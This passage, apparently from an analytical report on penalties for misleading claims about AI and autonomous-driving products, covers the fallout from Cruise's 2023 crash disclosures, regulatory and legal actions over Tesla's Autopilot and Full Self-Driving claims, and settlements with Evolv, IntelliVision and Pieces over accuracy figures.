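- **San Francisco's fire, police and transport agencies** saw the full video without interruption. They asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes.
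- **The utilities commission** got a phone call that did not mention the dragging, and received the video on 19 October. The Cruise employee says he offered to show it during the call; the commission's analyst says he did not.

The city officials' reaction suggests that the dragging was hard to miss in a clean copy. Cruise's staff also knew it was important. In a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, a company lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue". The same lawyer was among those asked to approve the written report that omitted it. Two people told the investigators that a colleague was relieved when the DMV didn't notice.

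Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but says nothing about GM's. Ten months after that report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned Cruise's written report to NHTSA, not its meeting with the DMV, but it is hard to reconcile with the explanation that poor internet connections and poor judgement were to blame.

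### Why the permit went first

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and driverless service. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. Two concerned the danger the cars posed, one was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and the last covered acts or omissions that made its testing an unreasonable risk. Cruise could still test with a safety driver at the wheel. KQED reported that the utilities commission quickly suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers as well.

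A permit is a powerful tool because the regulator can suspend it before holding a hearing. Under the order from the California DMV (2023), Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing, but the suspension had no end date and would stay in force while it waited. To regain the permit, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems, and the DMV's questions for reinstatement included why it had not shared complete data at the start. Investors and the FTC have to make the case against a company, but Cruise had to persuade the DMV, and it could earn nothing from driverless rides in California until it did.

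The DMV could also compare Cruise's account with a recording. It learned of the dragging from another agency and acted 11 days after it received the full video, whereas its case against Tesla's advertising took years. In the earlier formula for when a false claim is worth making, the chance of detection was close to 1, because Cruise had already given the video to one agency and shown it to three others. Chatbot developers, by contrast, usually keep their logs on their own servers, and most AI products need no permit.

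It's hard to tell how much of the suspension was punishment for the withheld account, because the DMV might have acted on the dragging alone. But Cruise never regained its driverless permits in California, even though it had developed a software fix by 2 November, when it filed a recall of all 950 of its cars. If the defect had been the only problem, the fix should have mostly solved it.

Having one dominant owner probably sped up the response inside the company, since many small backers might have taken longer to agree. Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere. GM then urged it to correct its reports to NHTSA, and on 3 November Cruise filed a version that finally disclosed that the car had pulled the woman forward. Vogt resigned on 19 November. By late January 2024, 11 employees involved directly or indirectly in the briefings had left.

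### Three fines

The fines came much later than the suspension:

| Date | Authority | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California utilities commission | $112,500 | 15 days without a full account |
| September 2024 | NHTSA, by consent order | $1,500,000 | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Justice Department | $500,000 | False report to NHTSA |
| | **Total** | **$2,112,500** | |

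The utilities commission imposed the legal maximum of $7,500 a day, according to Claims Journal (2024). IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* reported that Cruise had first offered $75,000. The NHTSA figure comes from The Verge's *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash*.

The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back the charge while the company keeps to certain terms. For three years Cruise must cooperate with government investigations, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* credits the company with investigating itself thoroughly, publishing the findings and parting with the employees responsible. Smart Cities Dive reported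 that the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened an investigation by January 2024.

Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, so the three fines together equal roughly seven hours of that year's losses, and about 0.02% of the $10 billion that GM spent on the company. The settlement with the injured woman, reportedly between $8 million and $12 million, cost several times as much as all the fines combined.

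### GM's shares and the investor suit

GM's shares fell, and the investors' complaint attributes the falls to three corrective disclosures. It links a fall of about 2.3% to the suspension and Cruise's first public admission of the dragging on 24 October, about 4.8% to the nationwide pause on 26 October, and about 3% to the recall on 8 November. Together the falls come to nearly 10%, or about $4 billion for a company then worth roughly $40 billion.

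The part of these falls that Cruise caused could be much smaller. They are raw falls, not abnormal returns, and on 24 October GM also reported quarterly results and withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike. The first investor complaint, filed by Rosen Law Firm (2023), also accused GM of misleading investors about defects in its airbag inflators, which suggests the lawyers weren't confident that the Cruise news alone explained the price fall.

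Kumar's 2025 ruling let the investors proceed against Cruise and Vogt over what reporters were told about the crash. Cruise argued that the news was already public because *Forbes* had, on 6 October, quoted a local politician on the dragging. Kumar rejected this argument because Cruise had declined to confirm the allegation at the time. She also let the investors proceed against Cruise, Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, over the claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy. Vogt and West allegedly received regular reports on safety risks and on how often remote staff intervened, and Kumar accepted this as enough to suggest scienter.

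In February 2026, Kumar dismissed the last claims against GM, Barra and two other executives because they had not made the statements still at issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). Cruise is still a defendant. The investors asked in May 2026 to sue as a class, and *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit* (Chiem, 2026) reports that Cruise opposed the request in September. Nearly three years after the crash, the court had not decided whether Cruise owed them anything. If GM ends up funding a payment, its current shareholders will be compensating earlier buyers, some of whom are also current shareholders.

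### Whether the crash closed Cruise

Cruise cut about 900 jobs, 24% of its staff, in December 2023. Early in 2024 it reduced the internal valuation of its shares by more than half, a steeper fall than the 38% average in the accounting-fraud study. GM planned to spend about $1 billion less on Cruise that year, but invested another $850 million in June. In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxis, expecting to save more than $1 billion a year. Two months later, Cruise cut about half of its remaining staff.

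GM's explanation was that expanding the service would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. This is credible. Cruise was losing billions before the crash, and GM kept funding it for more than a year afterwards, which it would probably not have done if the scandal had made it give up. Robotaxi companies also fail without a scandal. Ford and Volkswagen closed theirs, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Ford said that profitable driverless cars were still a long way off.

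This explanation is incomplete because the suspension made both commercial problems worse. Cruise lost its driverless revenue in its main market while its costs continued. Its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had received the same approval to charge fares in San Francisco on the same day as Cruise in August 2023. Waymo kept its permits and was providing more than 100,000 paid rides a week by the time GM gave up. GM might well have closed Cruise eventually, but losing the permit probably brought the decision forward.

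That also limits how well the $10 billion measures the penalty. GM had spent most of it before the crash and would not have recovered it by being candid with the DMV. The suspension took away the chance that Cruise would one day earn a profit, and investors' estimates of that chance had varied widely even before October 2023.

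## Tesla: ten years of claims about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla announced in October 2016 that every car it was building had the hardware to drive itself. Ten years later, the Full Self-Driving software it sells to car owners still needs an attentive human driver. California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after a crash, but it spent more than three years getting Tesla to change its advertising, and its final order did not include a fine. The largest sum at stake so far is a $243 million jury verdict over a fatal crash. That is less than a day's revenue for Tesla, which has appealed.

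### What Tesla claimed

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road. At Level 5 the car can drive itself anywhere. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines a steering feature called Autosteer with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a more expensive package that also works on city streets, and the driver has to supervise it too.

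Tesla's main claims, in order, were:

- 2014 and 2016: the product names. Tesla began using "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" in 2016, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).
- October 2016: the hardware. Musk said that all cars leaving the factory had the "hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy", as quoted in a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) by Tesla buyers. He also said that a Tesla would drive itself across the country within about a year.
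- From 2018: the crash rates. Tesla published quarterly figures in which cars on Autopilot went much further between crashes than other cars.
- 2019 to 2023: safety and timing. Musk told investors that the technology made driving safer, that it was "capable of zero intervention drives" and that full autonomy was close.
- From May 2021: the description of the product. Tesla's website said the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

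Tesla responds that it always told customers about the limits. It said in a court filing, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), that nobody could buy or use either product without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". Much of the litigation has been about whether those statements are enough to offset the headline claims.

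### Why the crash rates can mislead

Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile because pedestrians don't cross them and cars don't turn across traffic. A difference in crash rates between Autopilot miles and all miles therefore reflects the type of road as well as the use of Autopilot.

Suppose motorways have 0.2 crashes per million miles, other roads have 1.0, and Autopilot does not affect safety on either. Suppose also that 90% of Autopilot miles are on motorways, compared with 30% of all miles. The crash rate on Autopilot is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28 per million miles, and the rate for all driving is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76.

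| | Motorway share of miles | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, no effect on safety | 90% | 0.28 | 3.6 million |
| Autopilot, 50% more dangerous on every road | 90% | 0.42 | 2.4 million |
| All driving | 30% | 0.76 | 1.3 million |

In the first row, Autopilot has no effect on crashes, yet it looks 2.7 times as safe as ordinary driving. In the second row, it increases crashes by 50% on every type of road and still looks 1.8 times as safe.

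Tesla mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or a similar device goes off, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of the federal car-safety agency's findings. Only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag going off, so comparing Tesla's airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would make its cars look more than five times safer even if they crashed just as often. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link had missed, which can happen when a crash destroys the antenna.

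Researchers and developers can correct for some of this. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, controlled for road type using a study that had recorded people driving the same car models, and adjusted separately for drivers' age. Waymo's researchers publish separate human benchmarks for motorways and surface streets, broken down by the type and severity of crash, using a method described in Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025).

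In January 2017, NHTSA reported that crashes severe enough to set off airbags had fallen by almost 40% in Teslas after Autosteer was added. A re-analysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim*, concluded that the finding was not well founded. It used data obtained only through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit and found problems with the mileage recorded when the software was installed. NHTSA's endorsement had given investors less reason to question Tesla's safety claim.

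Motor insurers' records could provide an independent check on Tesla's safety claims. Insurers see any crash that leads to an insurance claim, including those too mild to set off an airbag, and they know how many cars they cover. But they often can't tell whether Autopilot was on, so they have to compare cars that have the system with cars that don't, and those cars may differ in other ways. Premiums are even harder to interpret because they also reflect repair costs.

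If an insurer charged less for miles driven on Autopilot or FSD, that would be better evidence of safety, because the insurer would lose money if the system were no safer. Tesla is well placed to set such a price because it sells car insurance and can combine insurance claims with data from its cars. However, it could also have a reason to offer the discount at a loss, to sell more FSD. The discount would be stronger evidence if it came from another insurer that had tested the safety claim on its own data.

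This evidence shows that the published rates can't support the claim that Autopilot is safer, but it doesn't show that Autopilot is dangerous. The lack of support would matter under the FTC's substantiation rule, but it is not enough to prove fraud, as Tesla's investors found.

### The federal investigation and recall

NHTSA opened an investigation on 13 August 2021, after 11 incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. The investigation led to a recall 28 months later. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla agreed to recall 2,031,220 cars, the oldest built in 2012, while "not concurring" with the agency's analysis.

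Tesla carried out the recall through a free over-the-air software update. The update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and locked drivers who repeatedly failed those checks out of Autosteer. By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

The evidence behind the recall was much stronger than the crash rates. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use, 29 of them fatal. They set aside 377, mainly because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the cause was unclear. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. In 109 cases, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 an attentive driver would have had at least five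 seconds to react.

These drivers had met Tesla's own requirements for staying engaged. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate almost anywhere. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, which may encourage people to trust the system too much. Other carmakers use words like "assist" or "team". On that view, the marketing was part of the hazard, and a software update that kept the name addressed only part of the problem.

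The update may not have worked well either. NHTSA opened a second inquiry in April 2024 after at least 20 crashes in cars that had received it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quotes the agency as saying it could not find any difference in how soon warnings began before and after the update when the camera that watches the driver was blocked.

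NHTSA is also investigating FSD. In October 2024 it began examining whether the system detects when glare or dust has blinded its cameras and warns the driver in time. The agency upgraded the investigation in March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. It now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this.

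### California's case against the names

The California DMV brought its case over Tesla's advertising in 2022, though the DMV's press releases give the date as November 2023, which may be when an amended version was filed. An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and proposed a decision that November. Electrek reported that the judge found the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla had argued that the DMV had known about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" for years without objecting.

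The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended.

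On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla would keep its licence because it had stopped using the word "Autopilot" in its California marketing. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026), Tesla had gone further than the order required by discontinuing Autopilot as a product in the United States and Canada. Four days before the announcement, Tesla had also sued to overturn the ruling and regain the right to use both names.

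The threatened suspension could have cost Tesla far more than a typical fine. Tesla's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $28.24 billion. If a tenth of its sales were in California, a 30-day suspension would have put about $900 million of revenue at risk, although many buyers would have waited a month. Tesla had defended the name for years but gave it up about two months after the threat became definite.

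The DMV moved much more slowly than it had against Cruise, mainly because a Tesla with a human driver needs no driverless permit. The DMV instead acted against Tesla's ordinary business licences, and held a full hearing first. The case was also about what a reasonable customer would take two product names to mean, so the DMV had no video that could settle it.

### Buyers who paid for self-driving hardware

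The DMV's order did nothing for people who had bought a car because of the 2016 hardware claim. They had begun suing in 2022. In August 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed California buyers of the FSD package to sue as a group. Her reasons, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025), included Tesla's failure to demonstrate a long autonomous drive with any of its cars. The hardware claim had been in the Autopilot section of Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024, and Lin thought thousands of people had probably seen it.

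The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on 16 October 2026. *Tesla Just Won in Court* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that customers could buy a car without opening the Autopilot page, so the plaintiffs could not show that every member of the group had seen the claim. The court did not decide whether the claim was true. Buyers can still sue individually, but a lawyer would cost more than most of them could recover. They can also try to form a smaller group of people who can show they saw the page.

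If other courts follow this reasoning, a company will face less legal risk by making its boldest claims on pages that customers have to look for, where investors and journalists will still find them.

| Claim | First made | What changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Autopilot" | 2014 | Tesla dropped the name in California by February 2026 | about 11 years |
| "Full Self-Driving Capability" | 2016 | Tesla added "(Supervised)" after November 2023 | at least 7 years |
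| Cars have the hardware for self-driving | October 2016 | The claim left the Autopilot page in August 2024 | nearly 8 years |

All three remedies change only wording, and none gives owners a refund or a car that drives itself. In September 2026, Tesla began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA immediately asked how Tesla had certified that the Cybercab met federal safety standards. But because the Cybercab is a new vehicle, even a flawless record would not show that the cars sold in 2016 had the hardware to drive themselves.

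### The $243 million verdict

The largest penalty came from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

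In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than" supported it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla may end up paying much less. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, but they disagree about which compensatory damages count. Tesla counts only its own $43 million share, which would limit punitive damages to $129 million and its total to $172 million. The plaintiffs count the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would put the cap at $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

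The appeal was pending in the Eleventh Circuit in the summer of 2026. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages. So has an insurers' trade body, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, which joined the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. Insurers cover manufacturers as well as drivers, and large awards raise the cost of liability claims generally, so insurers may oppose a verdict even when it moves blame away from a driver they cover. The association's position is therefore weak evidence of whether its members think Autopilot is safe.

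The $243 million verdict equals about 19 hours of Tesla's revenue at mid-2026 sales, and less than 0.02% of its $1.4 trillion market value. A verdict like this matters more as a guide to what other plaintiffs might win. Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could decide them, including one in September 2026 over another Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

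### Why the investors lost

Tesla's shareholders sued in 2023, alleging that Musk had misled them for four years about the technology's safety, abilities and progress. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that a district judge dismissed the case in September 2024, holding that some of the statements were not necessarily false. The investors amended their complaint and lost again. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 2 December 2025 and in January 2026 refused to reconsider.

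Tesla had said that its technology needed "a fully attentive driver", so the appeals court took Musk's safety claims to mean that a driver with the technology is safer than one without it, not that the car drives more safely than a person. The investors pointed to defects and to how often drivers had to intervene, but neither showed that the narrower claim was false.

Tesla's crash rates were supposed to prove this same comparison. The investors could not win by pointing out flaws in those rates, because a poorly supported claim may still be true. To show that the claim was false, they would have needed good data on crashes with and without Autopilot on similar roads, most of which Tesla holds. Cruise's investors had faced a similar difficulty with the claim "safer than a human driver".

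The other claims also failed. Musk had said the cars were capable of drives with no intervention, but the court did not read this as a claim of full autonomy because he had also mentioned that he still had to intervene himself. His sales of Tesla shares did not establish scienter either. He sold after the corrective disclosures, whereas a fraudster would presumably have sold before them, and he needed cash to buy Twitter.

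Two weeks after this ruling, the DMV found Tesla's advertising misleading. The two decisions are consistent, although they treat Tesla's disclaimers very differently. The investors had to show that particular statements were false and made with scienter, while the DMV considered the overall impression the marketing gave customers.

Other cases may still succeed. Federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Tesla's claims in 2024 (Claims Journal, *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing*, 2024). Investors have also filed a newer suit over Tesla's self-driving technology. In April 2026 Tesla asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it had already defeated "nearly identical allegations" (Ruscoe, *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*, 2026).

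### What the share price can and cannot show

Tesla's shares closed at $417.33 on 25 February 2026, up 37% in a year that included both the Miami verdict and the DMV's ruling. Many other things affected the price, so the rise shows only that neither event did enough lasting damage to outweigh the good news.

Legal victories have not obviously moved Tesla's shares either. On the day Tesla defeated the buyers' class action, its shares fell by 2.13%. The S&P 500 fell by 1.07%, so with a beta of 2 Tesla's expected return was −2.14% and its abnormal return was almost zero. The Nasdaq 100, which contains more technology companies, fell by 2.32%.

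The sums involved are too small to detect in Tesla's share price. If Tesla's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, an ordinary unexplained move changes its market value by about $42 billion, more than 170 times the Miami verdict. The recall cost Tesla little more than writing the software. Even a reputational loss would be hard to detect. In the UK study of regulatory sanctions, firms that had wronged customers or investors lost an average of 2.62% of their market value. For Tesla, that would be about $37 billion, which is within the normal range for a single day.

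There may have been no clear reaction because investors had already discounted the claims and learned little new from the authorities' actions. NHTSA's investigation had been public for more than two years before the recall, and the DMV's accusations for more than three before the ruling. Tesla kept warning investors that the technology might take longer than planned, and anyone could see that the cross-country drive had not happened on time.

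The less flattering explanation is that investors didn't care whether good evidence supported the claims. In October 2026 Tesla's shares cost 369 times annual earnings, a price that only makes sense if investors expect enormous profits from something Tesla does not yet sell at scale. It had 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions in the second quarter. If each had paid the full US price of $99 a month, they would have brought in about $440 million that quarter, less than 2% of revenue. Li's study of AI talk on earnings calls also found that investors rewarded the talk at once, and that any penalty for companies that had not backed it up came later.

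Both explanations may be partly right, because investors can disbelieve Musk's dates and still value Tesla for what he promises. Someone who thinks Tesla will eventually run millions of robotaxis has little reason to value the company less on learning that its 2016 cars had the wrong hardware, but should care a great deal about a regulator that could keep the robotaxis off the road. Haris Khurshid, an investment manager quoted in Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*, made this point about the DMV's ruling, saying that if regulators slow down Tesla's claims about autonomy, its AI story takes longer to turn into revenue.

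Share price movements on the days Musk made the claims would be a better test than movements on the days the authorities rejected them. If the shares rose abnormally each time he promised self-driving cars within a year, investors at least partly believed him at the time, and those who bought at the higher price paid more because of the promise.

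## Evolv, IntelliVision and Pieces: accuracy figures that regulators checked

Tesla's investors lost partly because Tesla held most of the crash data they needed. Evolv, IntelliVision, Pieces Technologies and Workado, all much smaller vendors, made claims that an outsider could check by testing their products on enough weapons, faces, patient records or essays. Each settled with a regulator between September 2024 and August 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. Evolv also agreed to pay its investors $15 million, but most of the fall in its share price followed an accounting error rather than doubts about its safety claims.

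### What Evolv told schools

Evolv sells Express, a walk-through scanner that uses AI to tell guns and knives from laptops and keys. Schools make up half its business, and more than 800 of them had the scanners when the FTC sued in November 2024. The agency alleged that Evolv had advertised Express as able to detect all weapons, ignore harmless items without people having to empty their pockets, screen faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%.

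It is hard for a scanner to avoid both missed weapons and false alarms. Schools can adjust Express's sensitivity, but a setting that catches smaller knives also flags more binders and water bottles. In October 2022 a seven-inch knife reportedly got past an Express scanner at a school, and someone used it to stab a student. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

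The labour claim mattered because staff cost more than the machines. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that the Granite School District in Utah pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for people to run the scanners. Over the four years, staff account for nearly 80% of the total cost.

For *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman obtained records from Dorchester County, Maryland. Over seven months, the county's scanners raised alerts on 33,515 of 145,460 scans, or 23%. Only 123 of those alerts, about one in 270, were for real weapons. The records don't show how many weapons the scanners missed, because nobody searched the people who were let through.

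Favourable figures also leave out how many weapons the scanners missed. In Prince William County, Virginia, the recorded number of weapons other than firearms fell by 72% in the first school year with Evolv. Students may have left their knives at home, or the scanners may have missed them. To find out, a school has to send known weapons through the scanner. The safety director of one California district had police officers do this and was satisfied with the results, although he said some small knives could get through on less sensitive settings.

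### The "independent" test

Evolv told customers that a "fully independent third party" had validated Express. The claim referred to a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

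Evolv also claimed that a British government agency, the National Protective Security Authority, had tested the scanner. The BBC reported in March 2024 that the agency does not do this kind of testing. Evolv then said that an independent company had "tested and validated" Express to the agency's standards, but that company told the BBC it was wrong to say the company had "validated" the system, according to Glancy Prongay & Murray's *Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc*.

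Claims about who ran a test are usually easier to disprove than claims about performance. Emails and drafts can show who edited a report, but measuring how many knives a scanner misses takes an experiment.

### The order and the right to cancel

Evolv signed the settlement in September 2024, and a judge approved it that December. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the terms, which bar Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs or testing without reliable evidence. The FTC's substantiation rule already required such evidence. Evolv said it disagreed with the allegations and was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness" of its technology (SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, 2024).

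Schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 got 60 days to cancel. The order excluded any school that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after it first used them. These schools were presumably excluded because they had seen Express at work before committing more money. But a pilot mostly reveals false alarms, not missed weapons. Evolv estimated that the eligible schools provided about 4% of its annual recurring revenue.

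Schools that cancelled did not get a refund. A school that signed a four-year contract in late October 2022 and left in late January 2025 would still have paid for 27 of the 48 months. The Supreme Court had held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision the FTC sued under allows only injunctions against present or future violations. Ferguson thought that even the right to cancel was on the "very edge" of the agency's authority, but he supported it because, he reasoned, enforcing a contract won by deception would continue the deception. *Holyoak Concurring Dissenting Statement Regarding Evolv* objected that the right to cancel rewrote existing contracts.

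Few schools seem to have wanted to leave Evolv. Cera and Koppelman found many districts standing by the scanners in the first weeks after the settlement. Their publisher's investment fund owned Evolv shares and so had a reason to prefer favorable news, but several districts told local reporters the same thing. The UK study of regulatory sanctions suggests that firms that wrong their customers lose business. Evolv's customers may have stayed because they trusted their own experience over the FTC's complaint, or because they had no alternative they liked better.

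### Separating the accounting error from the safety claims

Evolv's share price fell most on 25 October 2024, when the company said it had recorded some revenue too early or incorrectly for about two years. Some customers had side agreements that the accounts did not reflect. The following figures come from law firms that represent investors. The November 2022 figure is from Glancy Prongay & Murray's *GPM, Court-Appointed Lead Counsel in Pending Securities Class Action Against Evolv* (2024), and the two October 2024 figures are from a BFA Law complaint and the firm's *EVLV Class Action Notice*.

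| Date | News | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Reports that Evolv had altered the test report | 2.7% |
| May 2023 | Further doubts about the safety claims | 7.6% |
| October 2023 | FTC inquiry into Evolv's marketing | 13.3% |
| March 2024 | BBC report on the British testing claim | 3.5% |
| 25 October 2024 | Misstated accounts | 40% |
| 31 October 2024 | Dismissal of the chief executive | 8% |

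The share price falls linked to the safety claims compound to about 25% over 16 months, and those linked to the accounts to about 45% in under a week. All are raw falls on days that lawyers picked, and for a small, volatile company the falls of 2.7% and 3.5% could be noise. The shares also recovered between falls, from a close of $3.57 after the BBC's report in March 2024 to $4.10 just before the accounting news.

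Cera and Koppelman estimate that an error of $4 million to $6 million cost Evolv about $300 million in market value. The 40% fall is close to the 38% average in the accounting-fraud study, which suggests that investors punished Evolv much as they punish other companies with false accounts. The accounting and product problems may not be fully separate, though. Investors alleged that Evolv had booked revenue from unpaid trials, and sales staff may have offered those trials because customers doubted the product.

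The investors' $15 million settlement covers claims about the product, the testing and the accounts. It is about 9% of the estimated maximum damages and, according to the investors, more than twice the median recovery in similar cases (Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million*, 2026). Dividing it in proportion to the share-price falls would attribute roughly $5 million to the safety claims. The court gave preliminary approval in April 2026 and set a final hearing for 24 September (Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*).

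Other shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. Their proposed settlement, described in Evolv's *Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement* (2026), would pay shareholders nothing. At least once a year for five years, Evolv's board would have to discuss compliance with the FTC order, and the company's top lawyer would have to meet the marketing staff. The settlement would leave the defendants free to claim on their directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance.

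Evolv has kept growing. It added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026 (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform*, 2026), and its third-quarter revenue was $47.3 million, up about 10% from a year earlier (finanzen.at, 2026). The investor settlement equals about one month of revenue at that rate. The shares were at $5.00 that autumn, above their price before the accounting news (Earnings Whispers). The company still loses money, and it said in its 2025 annual report that it had not finished fixing its financial controls.

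### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

IntelliVision makes face-recognition software for products such as home security systems. It claimed that the software had "zero gender or racial bias", was among the most accurate on the market, was trained on millions of faces and could not be fooled by a photo or video. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for the claims about bias, accuracy and spoofing, and that the claim about training was false. The company had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, and test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, undercut its other claims, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*.

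Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. The company's own records show how many faces it used, and a single photo that fools the system disproves the claim that photos never do. "Zero bias" is harder to check because no finite test can show that two error rates are exactly equal.

Suppose the software wrongly rejects 1% of men and 1.5% of women. A test on 500 of each would produce about five errors among the men and seven or eight among the women, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need about 7,700 people of each sex. Investors or customers who wanted to prove bias would have to run a test of that size, but the FTC did not.

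The FTC's order against IntelliVision became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years (Faegre Drinker). It bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across sexes, ethnicities and skin tones. The security company Nortek has owned IntelliVision since 2018 (Hunton, *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*).

### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 error rate

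Pieces, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, called the figures "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its rate.

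A rate like this depends heavily on what the company counts. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 summaries, each containing 20 statements. They find 40 false statements, all in different summaries, and two of them could have harmed a patient. The company could then report any of these rates:

- summaries with any false statement: 4%
- summaries with a dangerous false statement: 0.2%
- dangerous false statements as a share of all statements: 0.01%

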